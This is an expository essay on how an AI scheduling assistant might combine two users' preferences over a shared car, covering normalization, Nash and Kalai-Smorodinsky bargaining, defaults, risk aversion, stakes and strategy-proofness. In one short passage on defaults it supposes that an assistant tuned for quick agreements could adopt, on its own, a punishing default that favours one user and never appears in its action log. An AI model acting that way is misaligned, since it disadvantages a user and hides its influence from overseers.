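To scale on the setting, the AI has to know the best and worst that could ever happen to each user, and where today's plans lie in between. It could ask Ana what chance of getting the free weekend, if the car would otherwise stay parked, would be as good to her as running today's errand. With her utilities of 150 for the weekend and 100 for the errand, the answer is two thirds. A small error can change the winner. In the original example, with k at 1, raising the top of Ana's range by 3% changes it from P to M. Peitler and Schlag's theorems also cover infinite settings, but only for people who have a best and a worst option.

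The broad method of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also needs the probability of each menu. They admit that people will often have very little idea where an option lies on such a scale, but reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not how people should try to make it. An assistant that has to schedule the car also needs a usable procedure.

When scaling on the frontier, the assistant doesn't have to list remote possibilities, but it must know everyone's preferences before it can scale anyone's. For example, Ben's worst frontier plan is P only because Ana likes P so much. The calculation can also be hard: when a group divides objects without using money, it is computationally intractable in general to determine whether a given person could receive a given object in some efficient allocation. Gonczarowski and Segev found a fast way to identify just the worst object each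 person could receive, which is all they need to set their scale.

A designer could approximate the setting by agreeing with Ana and Ben on a list of typical plans when they start using the assistant, then keeping the resulting k. This would secure the consistency that Gustafsson's argument requires, but k may become outdated. Updating the list after every trip would bring back part of the original problem. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that if the scale shifts as someone learns, they may choose an option knowing that, once they have, they will wish they had chosen another.

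## Nash bargaining

Range and variance normalization both set people's scales from a list of options, so someone has to decide what belongs on the list. Bargaining theory starts instead from the *disagreement point*, which is what each person gets if the group reaches no agreement. In the shared car example, this is the default, D, which is worth 0 to both Ana and Ben, so the utilities in the original table are also their gains from agreeing to each plan.

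The *Nash bargaining solution* is the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point. The product is 2,000 (100 × 20) for Ana's plan, P; 3,534 (62 × 57) for the compromise, M; and 0 for Ben's plan, Q. The assistant therefore picks M. If Ben multiplies all his numbers by ten, the products become 20,000, 35,340 and 0, so the assistant still picks M. Rescaling one person's utility multiplies every product by the same factor, so the rule needs no common unit. Adding a constant to Ben's numbers has no effect either, because it raises his utility for D as much as for the other plans.

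### Four conditions on a fair bargain

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill who fully know each other's preferences. They can agree on any option or on a lottery between options. He derived the product from four conditions, which Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, restates concisely:

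- **Pareto.** The rule never picks an outcome if another is better for both people.
- **Symmetry.** If the possible gains look the same when the two people trade places, both gain equally.
- **Scale independence.** Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number doesn't change which outcome the rule picks.
- **Contraction.** If some options disappear but the outcome the rule picked is still available, the rule picks it again.

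The last condition is called "independence of irrelevant alternatives" in the literature on Nash bargaining, but it is about removing options, so it is closer to menu independence than to IIA as defined earlier.

The car example can illustrate the proof. Dividing Ana's utilities by 62 and Ben's by 57 makes M worth 1 to each. P is then worth 1.61 to Ana and 0.35 to Ben, for a total of 1.96, and Q totals 1.75. No plan or lottery totals more than 2, because if one did, mixing a little of it into M would raise the product, and M already has the largest product. We then add imaginary outcomes until the possible gains fill a large square that is symmetric between Ana and Ben and has one side along the line where the gains total 2. In this square, symmetry and Pareto leave only one choice, a gain of 1 for each, which is M. M is still available when we remove the imaginary outcomes, so by the contraction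 condition the rule must pick M from the real options too. By scale independence, it must also pick M under the original numbers.

Roth showed that individual rationality, the condition that both people gain something, can replace the Pareto condition. Suppose a rule picked an outcome z when another outcome t was better for both people. If we shrink both scales until t lands where z was, the shrunken set lies inside the original one and still contains z, so the contraction condition requires the rule to pick z again. But scale independence requires it to pick the shrunken version of z, which is a different point. A rule that meets the other conditions therefore never picks an outcome when another is better for both people.

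Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out Nash's solution, because comparing P with M by their products also uses people's utility for D. Pairwise IIA forbids this, since it allows only their preferences between P and M to count. *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009) restates Nash's axioms in terms of preferences instead of utility numbers, and recovers the result by adding an axiom that preferences over unavailable options must have no influence. So if D is always on the menu, ranking plans by their products satisfies both IIA and menu independence. The rule ties Q with D, at 0 each, although Ben prefers Q, and its ranking doesn't satisfy the vNM axioms.

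### The exchange rate inside the product

M is still the best choice when the assistant may use lotteries. Moving one percentage point of probability from M to P raises Ana's gain by 0.38 points, or 0.61%, and lowers Ben's by 0.37 points, or 0.65%, so the product falls. Moving it from M to Q lowers Ana's gain by 1% and raises Ben's by only 0.75%, so the product falls again.

These percentages show how the product trades one person's gain against the other's. Near the solution, the product acts like a weighted sum in which each person's weight is one divided by their gain. Ana's weight is 1/62 and Ben's is 1/57, so k is 62/57, or about 1.09. This is within the range where M wins. The person with the smaller gain on the scale in use gets more weight per point. If Ben's numbers were ten times as large, his weight per point would be a tenth as large.

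In Nash's own example of barter, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Maximizing the plain sum would leave the ball with Bill, because he values it at 2 points and Jack at only 1, but their gains would then be 14 and 4, for a product of 56. At the solution, one of Jack's points counts as much as 2.4 of Bill's (12/5), so giving Jack the ball raises the product.

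The solution determines the weights, so they aren't available beforehand. Range normalization can set Ana's scale without any information about Ben, but under Nash's rule her weight depends on her gain, which depends on what Ben wants. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls such a rule a collective normalization rather than an individual one.

Nash showed that if Ana and Ben can pay each other and their utility rises in proportion to money, they should choose the plan with the highest total value and split the money gain equally. At the earlier prices of 40 cents for one of Ana's points and 50 cents for one of Ben's, M is worth $24.80 to her and $28.50 to him. Ben would pay Ana $1.85, so each would gain $26.65.

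*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the rule to a person's competing moral theories, as if the theories were bargaining. Each theory's gain is raised to the power of the person's credence in it before the gains are multiplied. An assistant could use such exponents to give a user more authority. If Ben's exponent were twice Ana's, the solution would be a lottery with a 78% chance of M and a 22% chance of Q, worth 48 to Ana and 67 to Ben. A doubled exponent, unlike a doubled weight in a sum, has a definite meaning without a common scale. Two users with identical preferences together have exactly as much influence as one user whose exponent is the sum of theirs.

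Because k changes with the options, bargaining over each decision separately can leave everyone worse off, as happened when normalization used a new scale for each menu. Suppose the car is worth 100 points to Ana and 40 to Ben on Monday, and 40 to Ana and 100 to Ben on Tuesday, and a user without the car gets 0. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the solution with equal exponents is a fair coin toss when there are only two plans and disagreement leaves each person as badly off as the plan they like less. Tossing a coin each day gives each user an average total of 70 points over the two days. If they bargain over both days at once, Ana gets the car on Monday, Ben gets it on Tuesday, and each gets 100 points.

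### What happens without an agreement

Suppose Ben paid for today's booking and can cancel it. If he cancels, the car stays parked, Ana gets nothing, and Ben gets a refund worth 50 points to him. With cancellation as the disagreement point, Ben will not accept P, which gives him 20, and M improves on his refund by only 7. The product of their gains is largest for a lottery with a 58% chance of M and a 42% chance of Q. It gives Ana 36 and Ben 75, so their gains are 36 and 25. Ben's option to cancel therefore leaves Ana 26 points worse off than M for certain would, even though he doesn't use it.

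Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give two reasons the disagreement point matters so much. It rules out every agreement that would leave someone below it, and it strengthens whoever has little to gain from agreeing. In the car example, the second effect begins when Ben's fallback is worth more than 14. Each point above that gives Ben half a point more and Ana about 0.7 points less.

It isn't obvious that Ben's refund should count this way. In *alternating-offers* models, two people take turns proposing a division, and both lose from delay. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the standard result that as both become more patient, they settle near the Nash solution. The outcome in such a model depends on what each person gets during the talks, which is 0 for both if the car sits unused. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, call it naive to treat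 an outside option as the disagreement payoff. Their strategic analysis predicts that the option has no effect unless a bargainer would otherwise leave to take it, and this prediction did well in their experiment.

Ben gets 57 from M, so he has no reason to cancel for a refund worth 50, and on this analysis M stands. If the refund were worth 70, he could credibly threaten to cancel, but Ana would need to offer him only 70, which would leave her with 43. Treating 70 as his disagreement payoff would instead give Ben 85 and Ana 22. An assistant that uses every outside option as a disagreement payoff in Nash's formula therefore gives people with good alternatives more than they could get by bargaining hard.

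### Who sets the default

When two firms negotiate, the facts largely determine the fallback, which is what happens if talks fail. A scheduling assistant may determine its own fallback, because someone has to program what it does when its users disagree. Moral theories have no natural fallback, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates. Three of these give different results when applied to the car, and the refund gives a fourth.

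| Without agreement | Ana's and Ben's fallback | Nash solution | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car stays parked | 0 and 0 | M | 62 | 57 |
| Each gets their worst efficient plan | 0 and 20 | 93% M, 7% Q | 58 | 60 |
| A coin toss picks P or Q | 50 and 60 | 87% M, 13% Q | 54 | 63 |
| Ben collects the refund | 0 and 50 | 58% M, 42% Q | 36 | 75 |

The second row is only a reference point, so no actual plan has to give both people their worst efficient result. The coin toss helps Ben, although it may look like the most neutral default, because he gets something from Ana's plan and she gets nothing from his.

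An unpleasant default can also shift the outcome. Suppose the assistant's rule is to cancel Ana's parcel pickup whenever the two can't agree, and she finds this 50 points worse than leaving the car parked. The solution moves to a 76% chance of M and a 24% chance of Q, which gives Ana 47 and Ben 67. The pickup is never cancelled, so the problem wouldn't appear in a log of the assistant's actions. A designer could favour Ben through this rule alone, and an assistant that learned to get quick agreements might develop a similar rule by itself.

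John Rawls rejected bargaining power as a basis for justice. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes his requirement that fair conditions for an agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up over time in any society. On this view, the assistant should ignore Ben's refund if he could afford the booking only because he is richer. But some fallbacks reflect legitimate claims. If Ana owns the car, her fallback is 100. No agreement can make her better off, so she keeps the car, which she would not do under variance normalization.

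An AI that only imagines the negotiation still has to make this choice. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements their stakeholders would reach.

One prompt in this 2025 proposal instructs a language model to list everyone involved, list the possible actions, and simulate how the stakeholders would negotiate as rational actors seeking mutual benefit. The terms a simulated Ana would accept depend on what the model assumes she gets by refusing. If nobody specifies this, the outcome of the dispute depends partly on the model's guess.

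It seems safest for Ana and Ben to agree on the default for the car before either knows which days they will need it, and for the assistant to have no power to change that default. They could then decide openly whether ownership and refunds count.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule

Nash's contraction condition has attracted the most criticism. Suppose the clinic cancels and Q disappears. M is still available, so Nash's rule still picks it. But Ben has lost his best plan and Ana hasn't, so one might expect his bargaining position to weaken. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) objects that the condition keeps the outcome fixed even when the loss of options greatly changes the balance of bargaining power.

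*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces this condition with *monotonicity* and derives a different rule for two people. Suppose new options let Ana get at least as much as before at every level of utility for Ben, while Ben's highest possible utility stays the same. Monotonicity requires that Ana not end up worse off. Nash's rule violates this in the car example. Without M, the largest product would come from a lottery with a 62.5% chance of P and a 37.5% chance of Q, worth 62.5 to Ana and 50 to Ben. Adding M expands what Ana could get, but the rule then picks M, which is worth only 62 to her.

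The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both people the same fraction of their largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as high as possible. Each person's largest gain is calculated using only agreements that leave nobody below the disagreement point. With D as the default, each could gain up to 100, so the rule makes their gains equal. It selects a lottery with a 95% chance of M and a 5% chance of Q, which gives each person 59. Without the compromise M, each would get about 56, so including it helps both.

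If Q disappears, Ben's largest possible gain falls to 57 while Ana's stays at 100. The rule now mixes M with P and gives Ana 76 and Ben 43, or 76% of the maximum for each. Range normalization on the menu had the opposite effect because losing Q raised the weight on Ben's points. Ben's loss is easier to justify in a negotiation, where he can demand less because he has less to hope for. As a matter of fairness, it seems odd that he should give up part of the compromise because the clinic cancelled.

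The rule is as sensitive to the disagreement point as Nash's. With Ben's refund as the fallback, it gives Ana 35 and Ben 76, almost the same as before. For machine learning with several goals or agents, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls the decision between multiplying gains and equalizing normalized gains "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser".

### A coin toss that no vNM planner prefers

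Peitler and Schlag object to both rules because neither can come from a planner with vNM preferences. Suppose the assistant must give the whole day to either Ana or Ben, and the day is worth 100 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Both rules pick an even coin toss, worth 50 to each. A planner whose preferences match this choice must strictly prefer the toss to giving the day to either person, which vNM preferences rule out.

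The vNM independence condition makes this impossible. Tossing a coin and giving Ana the day have the same result half the time, and differ only when the toss gives the day to Ben. A planner who prefers the toss to giving Ana the day must therefore prefer giving the day to Ben over giving it to Ana. By the same reasoning, a planner who prefers the toss to giving Ben the day must prefer giving it to Ana. These two preferences contradict each other. Peitler and Schlag note that the conflict is well known and affects any bargaining rule that gives people equal expected gains in a symmetric problem.

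The implied weights don't avoid this when the Nash solution is a lottery. The solution maximizes the weighted sum, but so do other options. In the refund example, k is 62/43, the rate at which M and Q tie, so a planner using that rate would be indifferent between M, Q and any lottery over the two.

Peitler and Schlag think an arbitrator should first rank the options rationally and then pick the best. They consider only options that leave nobody below the disagreement point, and propose dividing each person's gain over that point by that person's largest possible gain and adding the results. This is relative utilitarianism restricted to those options, and Marcus Pivato had already derived it as a bargaining rule in 2009. In the car example, the rule picks P by 1.20 to 1.19 when D is the default, as range normalization did, and picks M when the refund is the default. When the assistant can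 only give the whole day to one person, the rule scores Ana, Ben and the toss equally.

But a fair compromise doesn't have to maximize any planner's expected utility, because the vNM conditions describe one agent's preferences and a bargain between Ana and Ben doesn't have to express a third party's. Nash described a solution as the "amount of satisfaction each individual should expect", and he allowed for a fair bargain that uses chance to decide who gains. Preferring the toss isn't arbitrary either. Epstein and Segal's planner, who values fair chances, ranks two people's prospects by A(a² + b²) + 2ab, where a and b are their expected utilities. When A is 0, this is twice the product that Nash's rule maximizes if the disagreement point is 0 for both.

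The reply has the same practical problem as Diamond's view, which is that the tossing might never end. An assistant that bargained afresh after each toss would toss again, so it has to treat the agreement as binding, and its users have to trust that the toss was fair.

### Why caution costs a bargainer

Bargaining rules tend to give less to people who dislike risk. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* illustrates this with two people dividing a pie. Ana's utility is her share, x, and Ben's is the square root of his, √(1 − x). If they disagree, neither gets any pie. Ben is cautious, and he values a certain quarter of the pie as much as a 50% chance of all of it. If Ben's utility were also equal to his share, both rules would split the pie equally. The table also includes Peitler and Schlag's rule.

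| Rule | Ana's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 67% | 33% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 62% | 38% |
| Peitler and Schlag | 75% | 25% |

At an equal split, moving one hundredth of the pie from Ben to Ana raises her utility by 2% but lowers his by only about 1%. The product of their utilities keeps rising until Ana has two thirds of the pie. Ben's utility curve is steep near zero and flatter further up, so he cares much more about getting some pie than about getting more.

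The same curve makes Ben give way in a real negotiation. Suppose one of them insists on 60%, and the other can accept 40% or hold out for half at the risk of getting nothing. Ana would hold out if the chance of a breakdown were below 20%, but Ben would only if it were below about 11%. If he knows this, he has a reason to hide his caution from the assistant.

Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, find it puzzling that a more cautious bargainer gets a smaller share, because dividing a pie for certain involves no risk. Nash's model doesn't include a probability that talks will fail, so that risk can't explain the result. They also show that the result depends on how the theory represents caution. vNM utility uses one curve for both a person's attitude to risk and how much extra pie matters to them. Menahem Yaari's alternative theory separates the two, and under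 it the Nash division between two cautious people doesn't change when one becomes more cautious.

This makes it hard to justify giving Ben a smaller share when an assistant does the dividing. His utilities could be the same whether he dislikes gambling or is hungry and badly needs the first slice. When two people negotiate for themselves, the one who is more afraid of talks failing may have to accept less. But an assistant that acts for both and doesn't intend to let talks fail would be penalizing Ben for fearing something that won't happen.

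Caution can also help a bargainer. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) studies agreements that might leave someone worse off than no agreement. A cautious person needs better terms to accept that risk. If the compromise carried a chance of Ben being stranded at the clinic, his caution could improve his share.

Even without such dangers, only some kinds of caution weaken a bargainer. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that aversion to gambles that could end in a breakdown or a similarly bad deal matters most. Someone can be more cautious than another person about all other gambles and still be the tougher bargainer under both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. An assistant therefore can't apply either rule after asking only which changes to a plan each user would like. *Cooperative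 Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) considers a mediator who has only this information and in general can't find either solution. To find them, the assistant has to ask Ana and Ben about gambles in which they might end up with the default, since their answers determine how large each gain is.

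## People with very different stakes

Three variations on the shared car show how each rule treats people with very different stakes.

Suppose Ben's appointment could save his life, so that one of his points is worth 50 of Ana's. Or suppose he hardly cares who gets the car, and one of his points is worth a hundredth of one of hers. Both cases fit the original utility table. The remaining variation adds a fifth option, Z, in which the car leaves with the only copy of Ana's thesis in the boot. Z is worth −100 to her and 0 to Ben, and nobody would choose it.

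| | Weighted sum with the true k | Range normalization | Variance normalization | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four plans | Depends on k | P (k = 1) | M (k about 1.12) | M |
| Ben's appointment could save his life | Q (k = 50) | P (k = 1) | M (k about 1.12) | M |
| Disaster Z joins the list | Depends on k, as before | Q (k = 2) | Q (k about 1.77) | M |
| Ben is almost indifferent | P (k = 0.01) | P (k = 1) | M (k about 1.12) | M |

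Under range and variance normalization, the winner changes because of Z, which will never happen, and stays the same when Ben's life is in danger.

### A life at stake

With k = 50, Q scores 5,000 points, M 2,912 and P 1,100, so Ben gets the car. The weighted sum reaches this result only because somebody told the assistant what the appointment is for. The other rules can't use that information. Even if Ben forwarded a letter from his cardiologist, range normalization would give Ana the car for her errand, because his best plan would still count as 1 and his worst as 0.

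The outside information can be rough, though. Q is the best plan at any k above about 1.44, so an assistant would pick Q whether it estimated k at 5 or at 5,000. Precision matters only when k is close to a threshold, and there the two best plans are almost equally good anyway.

### A disaster that nobody would choose

Adding Z widens Ana's range from 100 points to 200, while Ben's stays at 100. Range normalization therefore sets k to 2, and Q wins with 200 points to M's 176 and P's 140. Under variance normalization, Ana's standard deviation rises to 67.9 while Ben's barely changes, at 38.4, so k is about 1.77 and Q wins with 177 points to M's 163. Before Z was considered, Ana got her errand under one rule and the compromise under the other. Now she gets nothing under either, because she has more to fear from Z than Ben does.

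A much milder Z would have been enough to change the outcome. Under range normalization, adding an option 3 points worse for Ana than the parked car changes the choice from P to M, and adding one 45 points worse gives Ben the car. If Z were worth −10,000 to Ana, k would be 101.

Adding a matching disaster for Ben, worth −100 to him and 0 to Ana, brings k back to 1 under range normalization and to about 1.01 under variance normalization. Ana then gets the car under both rules, so the outcome depends on whose disasters the person writing the list happened to think of.

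Vulnerable people fare badly if we take Z as evidence that the errand is a smaller part of what Ana cares about. Suppose an assistant plans dinners for a household where one member has a severe nut allergy. If the list includes dishes with nuts, the worst dinner on her scale could kill her. Her preference for curry over pasta then takes up almost none of the scale, and the others choose dinner every night.

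Variance normalization can soften this by giving unlikely options little weight. With 1% of the weight on Z and the rest shared equally among the four plans, k is about 1.17 and M wins. But a bad enough disaster overwhelms the small weight. If Z is worth −10,000 and still has 1% of the weight, k is about 26. Scaling on the Pareto frontier avoids the problem, since Z isn't on the frontier. Nash bargaining also avoids it unless the disaster changes the default, because mixing Z into an agreement would only shrink the gains.

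### Someone who hardly cares

Calling Ben almost indifferent requires comparing the car with something else. His vNM utilities can express a comparison with the rest of his own life. For instance, he might refuse to give up even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a holiday to get the car. But they can't express a comparison with Ana. The four plans alone show neither comparison, so a rule that uses only those plans scales his slight wish up to the size of her strong one.

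Range normalization happens to pick the right plan when Ben is nearly indifferent, but it can fail in a different household. Suppose Ana lives with two housemates who slightly prefer the car to stay parked because the street looks better that way. The only options are Ana's errand (P) and leaving the car where it is (D). Each housemate gives 1 point to D and Ana gives 1 to P, so the car stays parked by 2 to 1.

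Nash bargaining gives the housemates even more power. Moving the car would leave each of them slightly below the default, so either could block the errand alone. In the original example with a nearly indifferent Ben, the rule picks the compromise, M. Ana gets 38 points less under M than under P, while Ben gains the equivalent of 0.37 of one of her points. The rule multiplies people's gains over the default, so an agreement that leaves someone with no gain scores 0, even if that person could only have gained a little.

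Under Peitler and Schlag's rules, a completely indifferent person gives every option 0 points and so has no influence, while someone who cares very slightly has full influence. An assistant that estimates preferences from behaviour will rarely conclude that anyone is exactly indifferent, so normalization can give a small estimation error as much influence as a strong preference.

In ordinary elections, people who don't care can stay at home. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, point out that this sometimes protects a minority with a lot at stake. If 60% of voters weakly favour one side and 40% strongly favour the other, the minority wins once more than a third of the majority abstain. An assistant that infers everyone's preferences removes this protection, because it in effect votes on behalf of people who would have stayed at home.

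### Equal influence or equal weight for equal interests

These cases bring two ideals of fairness into conflict. Equal influence gives each person the same say in the outcome. Equal weight for equal interests means that a gain of a given size counts the same whoever receives it, so someone with more at stake has more say in that decision. Range and variance normalization are meant to give people equal influence, while a weighted sum that uses outside information is meant to give equal weight to equal interests. Nash bargaining doesn't follow either ideal closely, because what people get depends so much on the default.

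The best-known argument for limiting anyone's influence is the *utility monster*, which Robert Nozick described in 1974. The monster gains far more utility from other people's sacrifices than they lose. A planner who adds up utilities must then, it seems, let everyone "be sacrificed in the monster's maw". If Ben were like this, k would be huge every day and Ana would never get the car. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses the monster to illustrate why one might scale down preferences that really are stronger than other people's.

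Derek Parfit questioned whether the utility monster is coherent, since it is hard to see how any one life could go that well. Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, adds that a longer life doesn't help much. It would seem irrational to give up fifty guaranteed good years for an even chance of a hundred or instant death, so a hundred good years are apparently worth less than twice as much as fifty.

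Hausman's zero-one rule, from *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also excludes the monster, by making everyone's scale equally long. But it has odd results for simple creatures. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that moving a bacterium from its worst state to its best would count as much as doing the same for a human. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally, but accepted that animals would probably count as much as people.

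Suffering doesn't seem to have a ceiling in the way happiness might, and Chappell uses this to describe a monster that most people would want to help. It lives in agony for an extremely long time, and a resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare it a year of torture. If nobody owns the resources yet, giving them all to this monster seems right, even though one individual then outweighs everyone else. Chappell suggests that giving everything to Nozick's utility monster may seem worse either because we can't imagine that monster properly, or because it is already well off and we think benefits to the badly off matter more.

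An urgent patient like Ben is much more like the monster in agony than Nozick's monster. He starts from a bad position and needs the car once, whereas Nozick's monster would take it every day. If everyone had equal influence, Ben's chance of survival would count for about as much as an errand.

Chappell argues that spreading benefits evenly, as some people would still do, may be fair when people's interests are identical but is unfair when some of them need more. He discusses a case in which one individual is at −220 and nine others are at −200, and each of ten resources would give 2 points of relief to the worst-off individual or 1 point to anyone else. An even split leaves the worst-off individual at −218 and the others at −199, while giving that individual everything leaves all ten at −200. He grants that it is much less obvious whether people must give up resources they already hold,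 so his argument would be weaker if Ana owned the car.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey generalize the idea of equal weight for equal interests. They argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. Equal votes are then acceptable in national elections, where stakes are roughly similar, but not where stakes clearly differ. In their view, nobody supports equal influence for everyone over every decision, because that would open all important elections to every citizen of the world. Their principle also gives almost no say to the housemates who like to see the car parked, since they have almost no stake in the decision.

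They show that voting weighted by stakes gives consistent results. For each pair of options, a voter's weight is how much the choice between them affects that voter's interests. When k is 50, Ben's vote between P and Q has a weight of 4,000 and Ana's has 100. If all the voters follow their interests, the results match a ranking by total interests and can't form a cycle. (The totals can also give extra priority to people who are badly off.) Adding Z changes nothing, because Ana has 38 points at stake between P and M with or without it.

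Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes as interests, so feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to give someone a stake in it. They think measuring interests requires a theory of justice, which people disagree about. Angell and Huseby also want to weight votes, but in *The All Affected Principle* they think this criterion faces serious objections and defend a rival based on personal autonomy. Equal influence has the practical advantage that nobody has to settle these disputes first. It seems a reasonable default when stakes are similar or nobody can tell whether they are, but it is hard to defend once everyone, including Ana, can see that Ben's life is at risk.

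### Scales and budgets that cover many decisions

A scale that covers many decisions can supply some of the information that the four plans leave out. Suppose both people's scales run from dying to living on as usual. Ana would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying to get her errand done rather than leave the car parked. Missing the appointment would raise Ben's chance of dying by 1 in 200. Moving from D to P is then worth 1/10,000 of Ana's scale, and moving from D to Q is worth 1/200 of Ben's, so k is 50.

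The exchange rate this method gives still depends on comparing people, because it assumes that death is equally bad for both of them. It also rewards recklessness. If Ana cared less about staying alive and would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying for the same errand, k would fall to 5. The assistant would need reliable answers about tiny probabilities, which people find hard to think about. Still, both figures are far above 1.44, so Ben would get to his appointment even if the answers were poor. The method would also detect a user who hardly cares about the car compared with the rest of their life.

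A budget of influence requires less, because people show what matters to them by what they spend. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* similarly describes equal say as an equal amount of credit that each theory can spend on moving away from indifference. A designer could give each user 100 points a month to bid for the car. If Ana bids 5 points on each of twenty errands, Ben can get the car for his appointment by bidding 60.

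But if Ana needs the car only once that month, for a haircut, she can bid all 100 points and beat Ben. Under the budget, each person weighs a decision against their own other decisions, so it works well when people's needs even out over time but badly for someone whose needs are constant. If Ben had treatment every week, he would have only 25 points for each session.

In *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-Making*, Weyl describes a different allowance, under which each person may cause an equal amount of loss to others. Ben would use none of his allowance on a day when nobody else wanted the car. However, someone has to measure the loss to others, and Weyl notes that it is generally impossible to learn the scale of people's utilities without money payments. The simple points budget needs neither that measurement nor any facts about users' lives, but it only makes sense if the same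 people share many decisions.

### Minimum protections and measures of need

Even the true k may not protect Ben if enough people are on the other side. Suppose a whole street shares the car, one trip can cover everybody's errands, and all the other users have Ana's preferences. At a k of 50, the weighted sum picks Q with up to 34 such users, M with 35 to 48, and P with 49 or more. Forty-nine errands would then outweigh an appointment that could save Ben's life. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes John Rawls's general complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

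A minimum protection removes such plans before the assistant adds anything up. For example, the assistant could discard every plan that makes someone miss urgent medical care, then apply its usual rule to the rest. This requires a yes-or-no judgment about each plan, which is much easier to get than an exchange rate. The drawback is a sharp cutoff, since an appointment that falls just short of urgent gets no protection, while one just over the line takes priority over any number of errands. If two users have emergencies at the same time, the protection may also rule out every plan.

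Nash bargaining already guarantees each person at least what they would get under the default. If the default is that the car stays parked, Ben is guaranteed only an outcome no worse than missing his appointment. A designer could instead set the default so that anyone with a medical emergency gets the car. Ben would then keep the car, just as Ana would if she owned it.

Some decisions need stronger protection because only one person has a stake in them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive basic rights from this, including freedom of thought and control over one's own body. If a treatment affects only Ben, he should have all the power over that choice, whatever exchange rate is used to compare his preferences with Ana's.

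Outside measures of need provide the most information about stakes and require the most judgment. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, distinguishes standards that rely only on people's own preferences from objective ones. In his best-known example, a man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but his claim to help with the monument is weaker than his claim to help with getting food would be. Scanlon thinks preference-based standards often conflict with our intuitions about urgency and that we seem to use objective ones, but he finds the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular.

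One old proposal measures sensation to avoid judging needs. Karni and Weymark recall that in 1881 Francis Edgeworth used the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as a unit for everyone. If Ana can notice 10 steps between D and P, and Ben can notice 500 between D and Q, k is 50. But people who notice finer differences don't necessarily have greater needs, and this measure would give a wine expert, for example, extra influence over every dinner.

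For the car, a cruder measure is probably better. The clinic can confirm how urgent the appointment is and what would happen if Ben waited a week, so the assistant doesn't have to rely on Ben's account, which he has a reason to exaggerate. A few categories, such as routine, important and urgent, could each have a fixed exchange rate that the users agree on in advance.

Even with this much information, an assistant may still need to ask people what they want, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option they prefer. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make this point in defending their weighted votes against a similar objection. The assistant might learn from the clinic's letter that the appointment is urgent, but it would still have to ask Ben whether he wants the morning or afternoon slot.

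## What people gain by misreporting

The calculations so far used the utilities Ana and Ben reported. But both know that their reports affect who gets the car, and the assistant cannot check a number such as Ben's 57 for the compromise, M. None of the four rules is strategy-proof, which means each sometimes rewards a false report. Several theorems show that few rules would remain if a designer insisted on strategy-proofness.

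### Which rules are strategy-proof

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, starts from a result that he and Mark Satterthwaite had each proved earlier. If a rule never uses chance and has at least three possible outcomes, it is strategy-proof only if one person always gets their favourite. Gibbard then asks whether lotteries help. In his model people rank the options without ties, and their rankings determine each option's chance of winning. He gives three examples of strategy-proof rules, all of which he calls unattractive:

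- Draw one person's ballot at random and choose the option at the top of it.
- Draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.
- Toss a coin to decide which of these two procedures to use.

If the rule draws a ballot, yours matters only when it is drawn, and then you want your true favourite at the top. If it draws two options, a false ranking can change the result only by making the one you like less win. Gibbard's theorem states that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a mixture of procedures that each either count only one person's ballot or can choose only between two fixed options. If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose one when everybody prefers another, the only possibility is *random dictatorship*, in which each person has a fixed chance of deciding alone.

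Aanund Hylland proved that a rule using vNM utilities can't prevent lying any better than one using rankings, even though rankings leave out how strongly people feel. By his theorem, a strategy-proof rule that always chooses an option when it is everyone's favourite must be a random dictatorship. The theorem covers utilities scaled from 0 to 1 and at least three options, and *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. All four rules choose a unanimous favourite, but they can also settle on a compromise that is nobody's favourite, which a random dictatorship never does. Somebody can therefore gain by lying in some situation under each of them.

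For the car, an equal random dictatorship is a coin toss between Ana's plan, P, and Ben's plan, Q. It is worth 50 to Ana and 60 to Ben. Both would prefer a lottery with a 90% chance of M and a 10% chance of Q, which is worth 56 to her and 61 to him, but the toss can never select M. Dutta and colleagues describe a more extreme case with 1,000 voters and 1,001 options. Each voter has a different favourite, but they all share the same second choice, which random dictatorship can never select. Gibbard also proved that if a rule must always choose a lottery that cannot be improved for everyone, the only strategy-proof rule is dictatorship by one fixed person.

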